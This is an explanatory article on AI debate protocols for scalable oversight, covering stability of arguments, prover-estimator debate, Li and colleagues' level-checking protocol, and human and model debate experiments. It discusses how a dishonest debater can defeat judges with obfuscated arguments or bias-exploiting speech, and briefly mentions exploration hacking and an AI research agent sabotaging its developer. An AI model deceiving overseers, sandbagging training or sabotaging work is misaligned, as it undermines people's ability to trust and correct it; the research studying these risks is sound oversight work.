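Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the rules in July 2026, when they corrected their definition of stability. Suppose Alice argues that an old bridge can carry a 60-tonne crane, and her argument has four levels of subclaims. The parameter ρ determines how much each stage counts, and the designers have set it to 2 in advance.

1. Alice answers yes or no. She says yes.
2. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes, say 20%. A random draw that neither debater controls comes out as "yes" with that probability, and Alice earns 1/32 if it matches her answer.
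3. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too low, too high or about right. She says it is too low. She then states her subclaims, which are that each of six inspections correctly found the bridge sound. Under the combining rule, the bridge can carry the crane if at least four of them did.
4. Bob gives a joint distribution, meaning a probability for each of the 64 possible combinations of answers.
5. A second random draw picks one combination from Bob's distribution, and the combining rule turns it into a 1 (yes) or a 0 (no). Because Alice said "too low", she earns 1/16 × (result − 0.2). If she had said "too high", the sign would be reversed, and "about right" would have earned her nothing.
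6. Alice picks one of the six subclaims. Bob's overall probability for it, say 70%, is now the figure in dispute, and steps 3 to 6 repeat with twice the weight.
7. After four levels, the judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice earns the gap between the ruling and Bob's last probability if she called its direction correctly, and loses it if she didn't. This stage has a weight of 1.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

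Step 5 is a consistency check. If Bob's distribution implies a 50% chance that at least four inspections were correct, he has contradicted the 20% he gave earlier, and Alice earns 1/16 × 0.3, or about 0.019, on average. She profits from the contradiction only because she named its direction before she saw the new probabilities.

At the last stage, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate gives the judge the evidence. This stops her from tailoring the evidence to the branch that the debate followed.

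### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1 covers arguments with q subclaims at each step and d levels. It has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that on all but a small fraction γ of questions Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her tree, and that on all but a fraction γ her argument has a level of at most ρ at every step. Then she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, against any Bob, on all but a fraction 2γ of questions.
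- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with a limited amount of computing power who holds her average reward over all questions to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η. The designers can make η as small as they like by giving Bob more computing power.

With four levels, the honest reward is 1/32 if ρ is 2, and about 0.000017 if ρ is 9. An Alice who always lies earns at most η.

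### Where the proof uses stability

In the completeness proof, Alice tells the truth throughout, calls Bob's probability too low when a claim is true and too high when it is false, and always pursues the subclaim where his probability is furthest from the truth.

Write r for 1/ρ. Let e₀ be Bob's error about the main claim and eᵢ his largest error about any subclaim at level i. Bob's probabilities at level i imply some probability for the claim above them. Because the step is stable, that implied probability is wrong by at most ρ × eᵢ. Alice therefore earns at least

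r^(d+1−i) × (eᵢ₋₁ − ρeᵢ)

on average at that level. Since r × ρ is 1, this equals r^(d+1−i)eᵢ₋₁ − r^(d−i)eᵢ. When we add up the levels, the amount subtracted at each one cancels the amount added at the next, and the judge's ruling cancels the last of them. Only r^d × e₀ is left. Including the opening reward, Alice's total is at least

r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) × e₀.

This is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and for any ρ above 1 it grows with the size of Bob's lie, so he does best by telling the truth.

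The weights explain why Bob can't escape by correcting himself gradually. In the bridge example, overturning a conclusion takes three errors among six true subclaims, so each step has level 2. Suppose all four levels look like this and Bob starts by giving the true main claim a probability of 0%. He could return to the truth at once, or he could halve his error at each level, which is the fastest he can shrink it without contradicting himself:

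| Stage | Weight | Bob's error if he corrects himself at once | Alice earns | Bob's error if he halves it each time | Alice earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening estimate | 1/32 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Level 1 | 1/16 | 0% | 1/16 | 50% | 0 |
| Level 2 | 1/8 | 0% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Level 3 | 1/4 | 0% | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Level 4 | 1/2 | 0% | 0 | 6.25% | 0 |
| Judge's ruling | 1 | | 0 | | 1/16 |

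Either way he pays 1/16, twice what honesty would have cost him.

A fragile argument breaks this balance. If all nine subclaims must hold at every step, Bob can make his error nine times smaller at each level while the weights only double. By the time the judge rules, his error is 1/6,561, and Alice earns 0.00015 for exposing a complete denial of the truth.

Bob can do even better by accepting the main claim, then saying at every level that exactly one of the nine subclaims is false. He contradicts himself each time, but in the opposite direction from the one Alice named, and she loses about 0.70 on average. Alice could protect herself by always answering "about right", but Bob would then deny her main claim at the start and lose nothing, and she would earn nothing.

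### Why a dishonest prover cannot use a fragile argument

Soundness is the more surprising half, because Bob has to defeat arguments whose flaws he can't find. The factoring example shows how he does it.

When Alice falsely claims that x is prime, Bob runs a quick test and gives her claim a probability of 0%. Alice then divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into nine intervals and makes a subclaim about each one, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of x's two prime factors is in this range. If neither debater can do better than guess which interval contains it, Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This still implies a probability of 0% for the main claim, so he has not contradicted himself.

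Alice now picks an interval that Bob considers free of factors with probability 8/9. Suppose for simplicity that the judge could rule on it immediately. If she says 8/9 is "too low", she gains 1/9 in eight debates out of nine and loses 8/9 in the ninth, for an average of zero. "Too high" also averages zero. If she divides the interval again, Bob spreads his remaining doubt evenly over the nine smaller intervals, 1/81 to each. He can repeat this down to single numbers, which the judge can test by division, without ever knowing where the factor is.

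Most arguments are less symmetrical than this one, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities exist whatever strategy Alice uses. Bob is like a bookmaker who knows a gambler's methods. His odds can be wrong about individual races, as long as none of the bets this gambler would place makes the gambler money on average.

In the proof, Bob sets his odds step by step. At each level, he starts by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. If Alice could work out a bet that would gain her at least δ on average, Bob shifts his probabilities toward that bet and rescales them so that they are valid again. He repeats this until no such bet is left. This is online gradient descent, a standard method for reducing errors one correction at a time, and a known theorem shows that Bob needs at most a constant multiple of 2^q/δ² corrections.

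Nobody could carry out this construction, because finding each correction requires the true answers. It proves only that a Bob of limited size exists. Training would have to find him, or an equally good Bob, by other means. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters as an open question.

The soundness proof doesn't need stability because the bets already include the combining rule. The completeness proof does need a limit on how much the rule can magnify Bob's errors about the subclaims. In the soundness proof, Alice's bet at each level depends on what the rule produces from Bob's whole distribution, which is accurate enough to make the bet unprofitable however much small changes in the answers affect the rule's output. The only other requirement is that the rule gives the right conclusion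 when all the answers are right. ρ appears in the soundness bound only because the designers used it to set the weights.

Alice therefore gains nothing, on average, by making a fragile argument look stable. Bob only has to give probabilities that she can't beat, without proving that her sources share a flaw. For the nine mould tests, he could put 10% on all nine being wrong and 90% on all nine being right. If that is how often kits from the same production run fail, Alice can't gain from his estimate.

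### The estimator's computing costs

Bob must give a probability for every combination of answers, so the computation he needs grows steeply with the number of subclaims, q. His circuit has a size of about q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², ignoring a constant factor, where n is the length of the question in bits. Each extra subclaim makes the circuit a little more than eight times larger. Each gate may consult Alice, so Bob's computing budget is a multiple of hers.

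The bound is large even for small arguments. With four levels, three subclaims per claim, ρ at 2 and η at 1% of the honest reward, the formula gives about 250 billion gates for every bit of the question. The complete tree has only 81 leaves, so reading them all would be far less work for the judge.

The protocol has an advantage only when trees are very deep. Each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by q. It also multiplies Bob's work by roughly ρ², because η has to shrink along with the honest reward. For a unanimous majority vote among nine, ρ² is 3.24, so the number of leaves eventually exceeds Bob's work. If all nine subclaims must hold, ρ² is 81, and the bound on Bob's work grows faster than the number of leaves.

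These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model might need much less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the protocol in experiments, for instance by estimating Bob's uncertainty from the probabilities a language model gives to its possible answers.

### Using average rewards as a test

Nobody checks whether an argument is stable, but developers can learn something from Alice's average reward. With ρ = 2 and four levels, an honest Alice with stable arguments should average about 1/32, or 0.031. If her average settles well below this after training, at least one of the conditions has failed.

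A high average is informative too, as long as Bob is playing well. Rearranging the soundness bound gives a minimum for the share of questions Alice answers correctly. Suppose she averages 0.030, and that η and the remaining imperfections in Bob's play add up to at most 0.0005. She must then be right on at least 32 × 0.0295, or about 94%, of questions. If Bob is weak, the same average does not establish this minimum, because Alice could have reached it by telling lies that a better Bob would have punished. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

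They also prove a result about where training should end up if it works. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as possible. With Alice as the first player, Theorem 6.2 guarantees that she is wrong on less than 5% of questions under these conditions:

- Training comes within 1% of the honest reward of such an equilibrium.
- Bob's η is also 1% of the honest reward.
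- Alice can answer every subclaim, except on a very small share of questions.
- Her arguments are stable, again except on a very small share of questions.

With four levels and ρ = 2, each of the last two conditions may fail on at most one question in 3,200. With ρ = 9, the limit is one in 5.9 million. The limit has to be this small because Alice can lose far more on a single bad question than she gains on a good one.

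Measuring the average also becomes impractical as ρ rises. If individual rewards typically vary by about 0.1, it takes about 1,000 debates to measure an average of 1/32 to within a tenth of its value. For an average of 0.000017, it takes about 3.5 billion.

A disappointing average does not reveal what went wrong. In each of these cases, Alice averages 0.021 against the best possible Bob:

| Alice's situation | Questions she answers correctly |
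|---|---|
| She is always honest and right, but has only fragile arguments on a third of questions | 100% |
| She has stable arguments for everything, but lies on a third of questions | 67% |
| She is honest, but doesn't know the answer to two thirds of questions and guesses | 67% |

Training may also have stopped too early. Buhl and colleagues discuss exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce. Developers who saw only the average could not tell these problems apart.

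The outcome of a single debate is even less informative. In the simplified factoring example, Alice comes out ahead in eight debates out of nine while defending a false claim. Honest provers with stable arguments can also lose individual debates, because their guarantee is also an average over the random draws. The reward can therefore show whether many debates went as they should have, but it can't certify that any one argument is stable or true.

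### True arguments that lose

The drawback of this safety is that Alice can't reliably win with a true but fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that she may know how to break a question into subclaims she can answer, but have no stable way to do so. They say the protocol has to reject fragile arguments because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

But she needs only one stable argument for each question, however many fragile ones there are. Training should steer her towards the stable one because it earns the reward. In the code review example, she would write thorough tests for a program, so that the case for its correctness survives doubts about any one test.

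Buhl and colleagues examined how far a developer could rely on this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They compare debate with a hypothetical process in which people judge every branch of every argument. Debate can only approximate the result of that process, so the safety case includes the claim that small deviations would not change the answers. This is a claim about stability, and they left the space for its evidence blank because they did not know how to support it.

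They argued that the gap makes debate less useful but not unsafe, because unstable questions would get no answer. But the July 2026 rules require Alice to say yes or no, and the only sign of trouble is a low reward that shows up over many questions. A developer who wanted the system to decline unstable questions would have to add a way of recognising them, which is the original problem of checking stability.

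Another option is to handle fragile arguments separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most of them will be mathematical. Debaters could then prove the mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. This would not help with a long chain of ordinary reasoning, such as a legal argument or a diagnosis, in which every step matters and none can be written in Lean.

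### How much of the original problem this solves

Beth Barnes and the protocol's supporters disagreed about this in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading.

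Jacob Pfau asked why, and suggested two reasons. The first was that Barnes might have known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness. In that case, Pfau thought, the result should still be significant news to most people who had heard of the problem. The second was that Barnes might doubt that the proof matters in practice, since it shows only that a suitable Bob exists.

Barnes replied that the main point was probably that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post, where the aim had been to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Soundness had always been the easy part, so another way to get it did not achieve that aim.

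Irving had agreed with Barnes's first comment, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as progress. Pfau has a point, because the easy way to get soundness is to ignore suspicious arguments, which requires someone to decide which ones are suspicious. Prover-estimator debate doesn't require anyone to decide this, and an honest Alice can still win with a stable argument. But Barnes is right about the original examples. If an honest debater has only a long argument in which every step must hold, Bob can defeat it just as he would defeat an obfuscated one.

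How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters are in that position. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Pfau thought debate's practical value would depend on how expensive it is to train with.

Barnes also pointed out that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying. The reward for honesty, 1/ρ^(d+1), reflects this trade-off. An argument with one level and a ρ of about 5.7 gives the same reward as one with four levels and a ρ of 2. Barnes had understood the 2025 definition to exclude every argument in which errors can add up. The corrected definition allows such arguments at a high ρ, but the reward for honesty soon becomes too small to be useful.

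### Limits of the proof

The soundness guarantee holds on average over the training questions. If 3% of those questions concern one chemical and Alice is wrong about all of them, her overall error rate can still be below 5%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that some kind of averaging is unavoidable, but have not proved it.

The guarantee also depends on Bob being able to do whatever Alice can. If he can't, she might recognise a pattern that he missed, place bets that his probabilities did not allow for, and win with a false claim. In the proof, Bob consults Alice at every gate of his circuit. Besides using similar models, Irving suggested letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or her context.

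This protocol, too, needs a valid combining rule. Buhl and colleagues explain that a rule can look valid when it isn't if the same word has different senses in different subclaims. Alice might argue that a shipment of grain contains only safe pesticides, and that grain containing only safe pesticides can't harm anyone. If "safe" means "licensed" in the first subclaim and "harmless at any dose" in the second, both can be true of a dangerous shipment.

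A judge who sees only one branch of the argument would never compare the two meanings. In some other forms of debate, Bob could cross-examine Alice about the word, and she would lose for being inconsistent. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate has no such penalty, though they hope a later protocol can combine the two.

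## Whether a protocol must know the stability level in advance

Nobody checks how stable an argument is in prover-estimator debate, but the designers must guess the stability level, ρ, before the debate starts. This guess determines how quickly the stakes rise from one stage to the next. If it is too low, a dishonest Bob can take reward from an honest Alice, and if it is too high, there is almost no reward for honesty. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that needs a limit on the level but no guess, because Bob calculates the level of each step from Alice's answers.

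### When the setting is too low

Suppose the designers choose ρ, but Alice's steps really have level s. In the proof that honesty pays, the most Bob can take from Alice at one level cancels what she gains at the next. If s and ρ differ, the two amounts no longer cancel. Write r for 1/ρ, e₀ for Bob's error about the main claim and eᵢ for his largest error at level i. Alice can then count on an average of only

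r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) × e₀ − (s − ρ) × (r^d × e₁ + r^(d−1) × e₂ + … + r × e_d).

The last part is zero when s equals ρ. When s is larger, every error Bob makes about a subclaim can reduce Alice's reward in proportion to s − ρ.

In the bridge example, ρ is 2 and the conclusion requires four correct inspections out of six, which gives a stability level of 2. Suppose it requires five instead, which gives a stability level of 3. Bob first accepts the true main claim. At every later level of the debate, he gives each subclaim a probability 3.3 percentage points too low, and clusters these errors so that they overturn the conclusion as often as possible. Alice loses 1/32 on average, which is her entire reward for honesty. If he is 33 points off at every level of the debate, she ends up losing 0.28.

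A much smaller misjudgement can also cost her the reward. With four levels and ρ set to 2, Bob can eliminate her reward once the true level exceeds about 2.07. Always answering "about right" doesn't solve the problem, and if the true level exceeds about 2.14, no combination of answers guarantees her any reward.

A liar gains nothing from the designers' mistake, because the soundness proof doesn't depend on stability. The mistake only makes true arguments lose.

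### When the setting is too high

Suppose Alice's steps have level 2, but cautious designers set ρ to 4. With four levels, her guaranteed reward falls from 1/32 to 1/1,024. If individual rewards vary by about 0.1, measuring the average to within a tenth of its value takes about a million debates instead of about a thousand. The bound on Bob's computation also grows about a thousandfold, because his errors have to shrink along with her reward. Guaranteeing that training leaves Alice wrong on less than 5% of questions requires her arguments to be unstable on at most one question in 102,400, instead of one in 3,200.

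Other protocols also need such a number in advance, and some can fail if it is wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out rules for doubly-efficient debate when human judgements vary each time the same question is asked. The designers fix a constant K, which limits how much small changes in the probabilities of those judgements can change the result. The judge then tolerates errors of up to about 1/(600K) in the probabilities Alice reports. Even with K at 1, settling one disputed probability takes at least 19 million samples, and doubling K quadruples that number. If the designers set K too low, Alice can make many errors that are each small enough for the judge to tolerate but together change the result.

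Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, study a protocol with one prover and no opponent. The verifier saves the AI system's state and returns to it before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. The guarantee covers only results that would stay the same if any fraction ε of the outside judgements behind them were wrong. The verifier makes roughly 1/ε checks of these judgements. In one experiment, it made about 76 checks on computations with up to 67 million judgements. If just one of 67 million judgements decides the result, a dishonest prover can falsify it, and 76 checks will almost certainly miss the error.

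### Calculating the level during the debate

Li and colleagues avoid this danger by checking the level at each step. Everyone agrees on the combining rule, the number of levels d and a cap on the level, ρ, before the debate. It then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims and answers each one. If her answers don't produce her conclusion under the combining rule, she loses.
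3. Bob calculates the stability level at her answers by solving the linear program. If it is above ρ, she loses.
4. Bob uses the weights from the same calculation to pick a subclaim at random. Alice now has to defend her answer to that subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. After d levels, the judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the ruling.

Suppose Alice claims that a harbour was open on a certain day in 1850. The cap is 2, there are two levels, and a claim holds if at least two of its three subclaims do. Alice says that three named ships all docked that day. Her answers give level 1.5, so she passes the check, and Bob picks each ship with probability 1/3.

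He picks the second ship. Alice says that its log and the customs book both record its arrival, but concedes that the newspaper doesn't. With two true subclaims out of three, a single error would overturn her conclusion. The level is therefore 2, which the cap just allows. Bob ignores the newspaper and picks one of the other two documents at random, and the judge checks that document.

If the harbour was closed and the rule is valid, at least two of the three ships did not dock, so Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 2/3. When he does, at least one of the two documents Alice cites for that ship must fail to record its arrival, so he finds a false leaf at least half the time. Alice therefore loses with probability at least 1/3, which is above the 1/4 that the cap guarantees. Even at 1/4 per debate, eleven debates would catch her with 95% probability.

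If the agreed rule had required all three documents, the level would have been 3, and Alice would have lost at the check even if all three documents recorded the arrival.

A judge could read all nine documents in this small example, but debate saves work on wider trees. Li and colleagues give the example of 99 published papers, two thirds of which support a claim that needs a majority. The stability level is just under 4. With four such steps, the tree has about 96 million leaves, but about 680 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability.

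### Who needs to know the level

Bob needs only the stability level at Alice's claimed answers, which he can calculate. Nobody has to know, estimate or prove the level at the correct answers. The cap is chosen according to how much checking the judge can do, and a bad choice does less harm than in the other protocols. A cap that is too low makes an honest Alice fail the check, though everyone can see why, and one that is too high makes the judge run more debates than necessary. With four levels, a cap of 2 requires 47 debates for a 95% chance of catching a lie, and a cap of 4 requires about 765.

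Alice could choose the cap instead of the designers, because the guarantee holds for any value. She would announce it before the first debate, and the judge could then run the matching number of debates or refuse if there are too many. She gains nothing by announcing a low cap, because she then has to keep every step below it.

Li and colleagues apply the same cap to every step, but their proof also works with a limit on the product of the levels along the path. This would help with arguments that have one fragile step, which AISI expects to be common. Suppose one of four steps depends on all nine of its subclaims and the other three steps are unanimous majority votes. The cap must be 9 to admit the fragile step, which means about 19,700 debates. The product of the four levels is about 52, so a limit on the product would require about 156 debates.

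The check also makes a loss easier to interpret than in prover-estimator debate. Alice loses either at the stability check or at a leaf she answered wrongly. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim never loses at a leaf, so a loss there means she made a false claim. A loss at the check is less informative, because a dishonest Alice defending a false subclaim could deliberately offer a fragile step so that the judge records her argument as fragile instead of false. The judge should therefore still count a failed check as a loss, as the proof requires.

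### What honest debaters can count on

An honest Alice wins every debate, whatever Bob does, if she has a tree whose levels are below the cap and can answer every subclaim in it. In the example with 99 papers, she must answer 396 subclaims in each debate. Her guarantee in prover-estimator debate is weaker because it covers only her average reward.

The protection against lies is also stronger. It applies to each question separately, so Alice can't hide consistent errors about one chemical among correct answers about everything else. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had thought that some averaging over questions was probably unavoidable. The new paper, which four of them co-wrote, avoids it by having Bob check Alice's claimed answers and sample from them, so he no longer needs probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth.

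Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is their best choice whatever the other does. This is right for an Alice who meets the conditions, since she always wins. It is less exact for Bob, because if he knows which subclaim is false, he does better by choosing it than by picking at random. But random picks are enough to catch a liar over many debates, and they work against every strategy Alice might use. In prover-estimator debate, a good strategy for Bob can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes training harder. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an ordinary computer program could play Bob, as long as the steps are small enough for the linear program.

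The guarantees assume that Alice always answers correctly and the judge always rules correctly, and repeating the debate makes mistakes matter more. Suppose Alice is right about the main claim but loses one debate in a thousand because it ends at a leaf she answered wrongly. She then has about an even chance of winning all 680 debates in the example. The judge could instead allow a few losses. A false claim loses at least 0.44% of debates and her true claim loses 0.1%, so about 3,000 debates would usually be enough to tell them apart.

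Errors by the judge are harder to allow for. If the judge misjudges one leaf in a hundred, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates, which is more than the minimum loss rate guaranteed for a liar. As the combined level rises, the judge has to decide more debates, and decide them more accurately.

### Whether another protocol could do better

Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware* defines the term as optimal on every input, not only in the worst case or on average. An algorithm can be optimal in the worst case and still take far too long on easy inputs.

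For debate, the comparison counts the human judgements that Bob and the judge consult. It covers every method that treats human judgement as a black box, meaning the method learns about it only by asking questions and seeing the answers. Li and colleagues give these rival methods generous conditions. Bob is honest and works with the judge, both can see the entire tree, and they can talk to Alice as much as they like and choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

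Suppose every step has a stability level of at least ρ at the correct answers. Li and colleagues prove that, for any method that uses m questions, some other set of human judgements reverses the truth of the main claim but changes the method's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. A method that is right at least 95% of the time under both sets of judgements therefore needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions.

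The proof works by finding leaves that the method rarely asks about. At the top step, at least one sensitive set of subclaims receives at most 1/ρ of the questions. Each subclaim in that set has another sensitive set below it, which receives at most 1/ρ of the questions asked below that subclaim. Repeating this for d levels gives a set of leaves that receives at most 1/ρ^d of all the questions. The alternative judgements reverse exactly these leaves, which overturns the main claim. Alice says the same things in both cases, so Bob and the judge can detect the difference only by asking about one of the reversed leaves.

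The table compares this minimum with what the protocol requires for trees with four levels. The minimum shown is for a method that always accepts true claims and rejects false ones with 95% probability, which raises it slightly to 0.95 × ρ^d.

| Combining rule and correct answers | Level | Leaves | Fewest judgements any such method needs | Debates under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine; all nine true | 1.8 | 6,561 | 10 | 30 |
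| Majority of nine; six true | 3 | 6,561 | 77 | about 240 |
| Majority of 99; 66 true | 3.9 | about 96 million | 216 | about 680 |
| All nine must hold; all nine do | 9 | 6,561 | 6,233 | about 19,700 |

The protocol needs about three times the minimum number of debates in every row. It stays this close to the minimum only if the cap matches the argument's levels. With a cap of 4, the judge would run about 765 debates on the argument in the first row, when 30 would be enough.

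The minimum applies to a particular tree, so Alice may be able to reduce the work of checking by finding a better one. It also assumes that every leaf is a different question, so it doesn't cover cases like the nine subclaims that depend on one thermometer reading.

Li and colleagues note that the minimum for independent leaves also follows from earlier work by Gilmer and colleagues on rules that feed into one another. *How to Avoid Debate* describes a related earlier result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan for protocols with a single prover. If an outcome depends on every one of many unpredictable judgements, the verifier has to check them all.

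### How much of this work falls to the judge

The minimum includes both Bob's questions and the judge's. If Bob can predict how the judge would rule, he can test leaves himself and show the judge only a false one. The judge might then have very little to read.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to a mistake. If there are a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to find out which step Bob means and three more to check it. This requires that Bob can always find the mistake. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves open whether so few bits would be enough if their computing power were limited.

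Li and colleagues suggest two ways a future protocol might get past their minimum, one of which is to know more about human judgement than a black box reveals. In *How to Avoid Debate*, a verifier needs only one query when the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, but nobody has found a comparable structure in human judgement.

The other option is to exploit Alice's limits. The minimum allows for an Alice with unlimited computing power, but a real Alice can do only about as much as Bob. A protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems, which would bring it closer to what Barnes wanted for long proofs. Li and colleagues leave open whether such a protocol exists. Until someone finds one, an honest debater whose only argument is long and depends on every step will need roughly as many checks as the argument has leaves.

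### Why the combining rule still matters

Both the protocol and the proof of the minimum assume that the combining rule is valid, so neither protects against true subclaims that lead to a false conclusion. In the harbour example, a clerk might have copied the expected arrivals into the customs book in advance, and the newspaper might have printed its list from that book. Alice could then describe every document accurately and win every debate, even though the harbour was closed.

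The table counts only rulings on leaves, so checking the combining rule is additional work. In the example with 99 papers, 680 debates could pass through more than 1,300 different steps, and a person would have to confirm that the rule is valid at each one. Li and colleagues assume that this is easy. If it takes longer than ruling on a leaf, the judge will spend most of their time checking validity, and the theorems put no limit on that time.

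## What happened when people and models debated

The proofs assume that an honest debater can find a suitable argument and that the judge rules correctly on each leaf. Barnes and Christiano tested both assumptions with people in 2020 and had problems with each. Later experiments, most of them with language models, have measured how often judges reach the right answer, but not whether they can tell a stable argument from a fragile one.

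### Physics debates between people

In the 2020 debates, one person argued for the right answer to a physics question and another for a wrong one, and a judge chose between them. The judge had to be a careful thinker who knew little physics. Barnes and Christiano hired the first judges through the recruitment site Positly, but these judges often paid too little attention or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a short test of attention and reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

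In free-form debates, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers introduced stricter rules. Each debater stated a set of claims and objected to the other's, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. The winner of the last round won the debate. Debaters lost a small part of their score when they chose where the debate went next, so a dishonest debater could not keep returning to the same question.

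The scoring also had to handle probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewarded whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. The researchers used a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence heavily enough that 98% scores better on average.

These rules dealt with evasion, but dishonest debaters could still obfuscate. The published examples include trees of subclaims supporting wrong answers about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without checking every subclaim. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying, and that a judge could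 not distinguish it from an honest one.

The honest trees were unwieldy too. Some already had about 30 subclaims when less than half of the tree was written out. One tree, for a question called "Three bergs", had more than 20 subclaims, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf.

The debaters also disagreed very little at the leaves of the honest trees, where the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. But if a conclusion needs 25 leaves to hold, a dishonest debater can deny it outright by claiming a 4% chance of error in each, as long as no two errors ever occur together. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

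Honest arguments grew this long because experts often know things for reasons they cannot state briefly to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano thought that in many cases experts can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. A physicist who relies on an intuition has to justify it in the debate, and each justification adds subclaims.

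The project showed that obfuscated arguments arise when people debate, not only in examples from cryptography. The researchers therefore concluded that random checking can justify trust only in small or robust arguments. But they did not set out to measure how often the problem occurs. *Writeup*, an earlier report on the project, describes improving the rules as fast as possible, mostly through internal tests instead of outside judges and debaters. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically.

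The results may not carry over to trained AI systems either. Barnes suggested that people may not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments, so a model trained to win might do it better. Training might also teach honest debaters to find more stable arguments. Barnes later suspected that the honest debaters of 2020 had overlooked such arguments, and the notes on the "Three bergs" tree give this suspicion some support. The tree's author expected the honest side to lose if the judge ruled on one subclaim, and admitted to not having thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support it. The honest debater would have had to restructure that part of the argument. The trees therefore show how fragile these debaters' arguments were, but a better-prepared debater might have found more stable arguments for the same answers.

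### Debates that the judge can read in full

Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion, but gave mixed results when judges could see it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when the debaters were trained. Researchers have since used stronger models and more judges, but mostly with short debates that the judge reads in full.

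Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, each making three statements of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single model argue for one answer did not help. When language models judged the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

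The improvement among people is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. The 2020 trees needed judges who could tell 96% from certainty. A leaf should be easier to judge than a whole question about an unfamiliar technology, but Carro and colleagues did not break their questions into leaves, so we can't tell from their results how much easier.

Judges may also respond to things unrelated to an argument's strength. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

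The fallacies come closest to testing whether judges can carry out the validity check. They included hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, in which the evidence does not support the conclusion as the speaker suggests. The estimated shift was 7.1 points, but too few people judged these debates to rule out zero effect. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the average shift may be larger than for unselected attempts at manipulation.

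In some experiments the judge can check the answer directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the judge's score rose compared with hearing only the first model defend its answer. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

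| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 |
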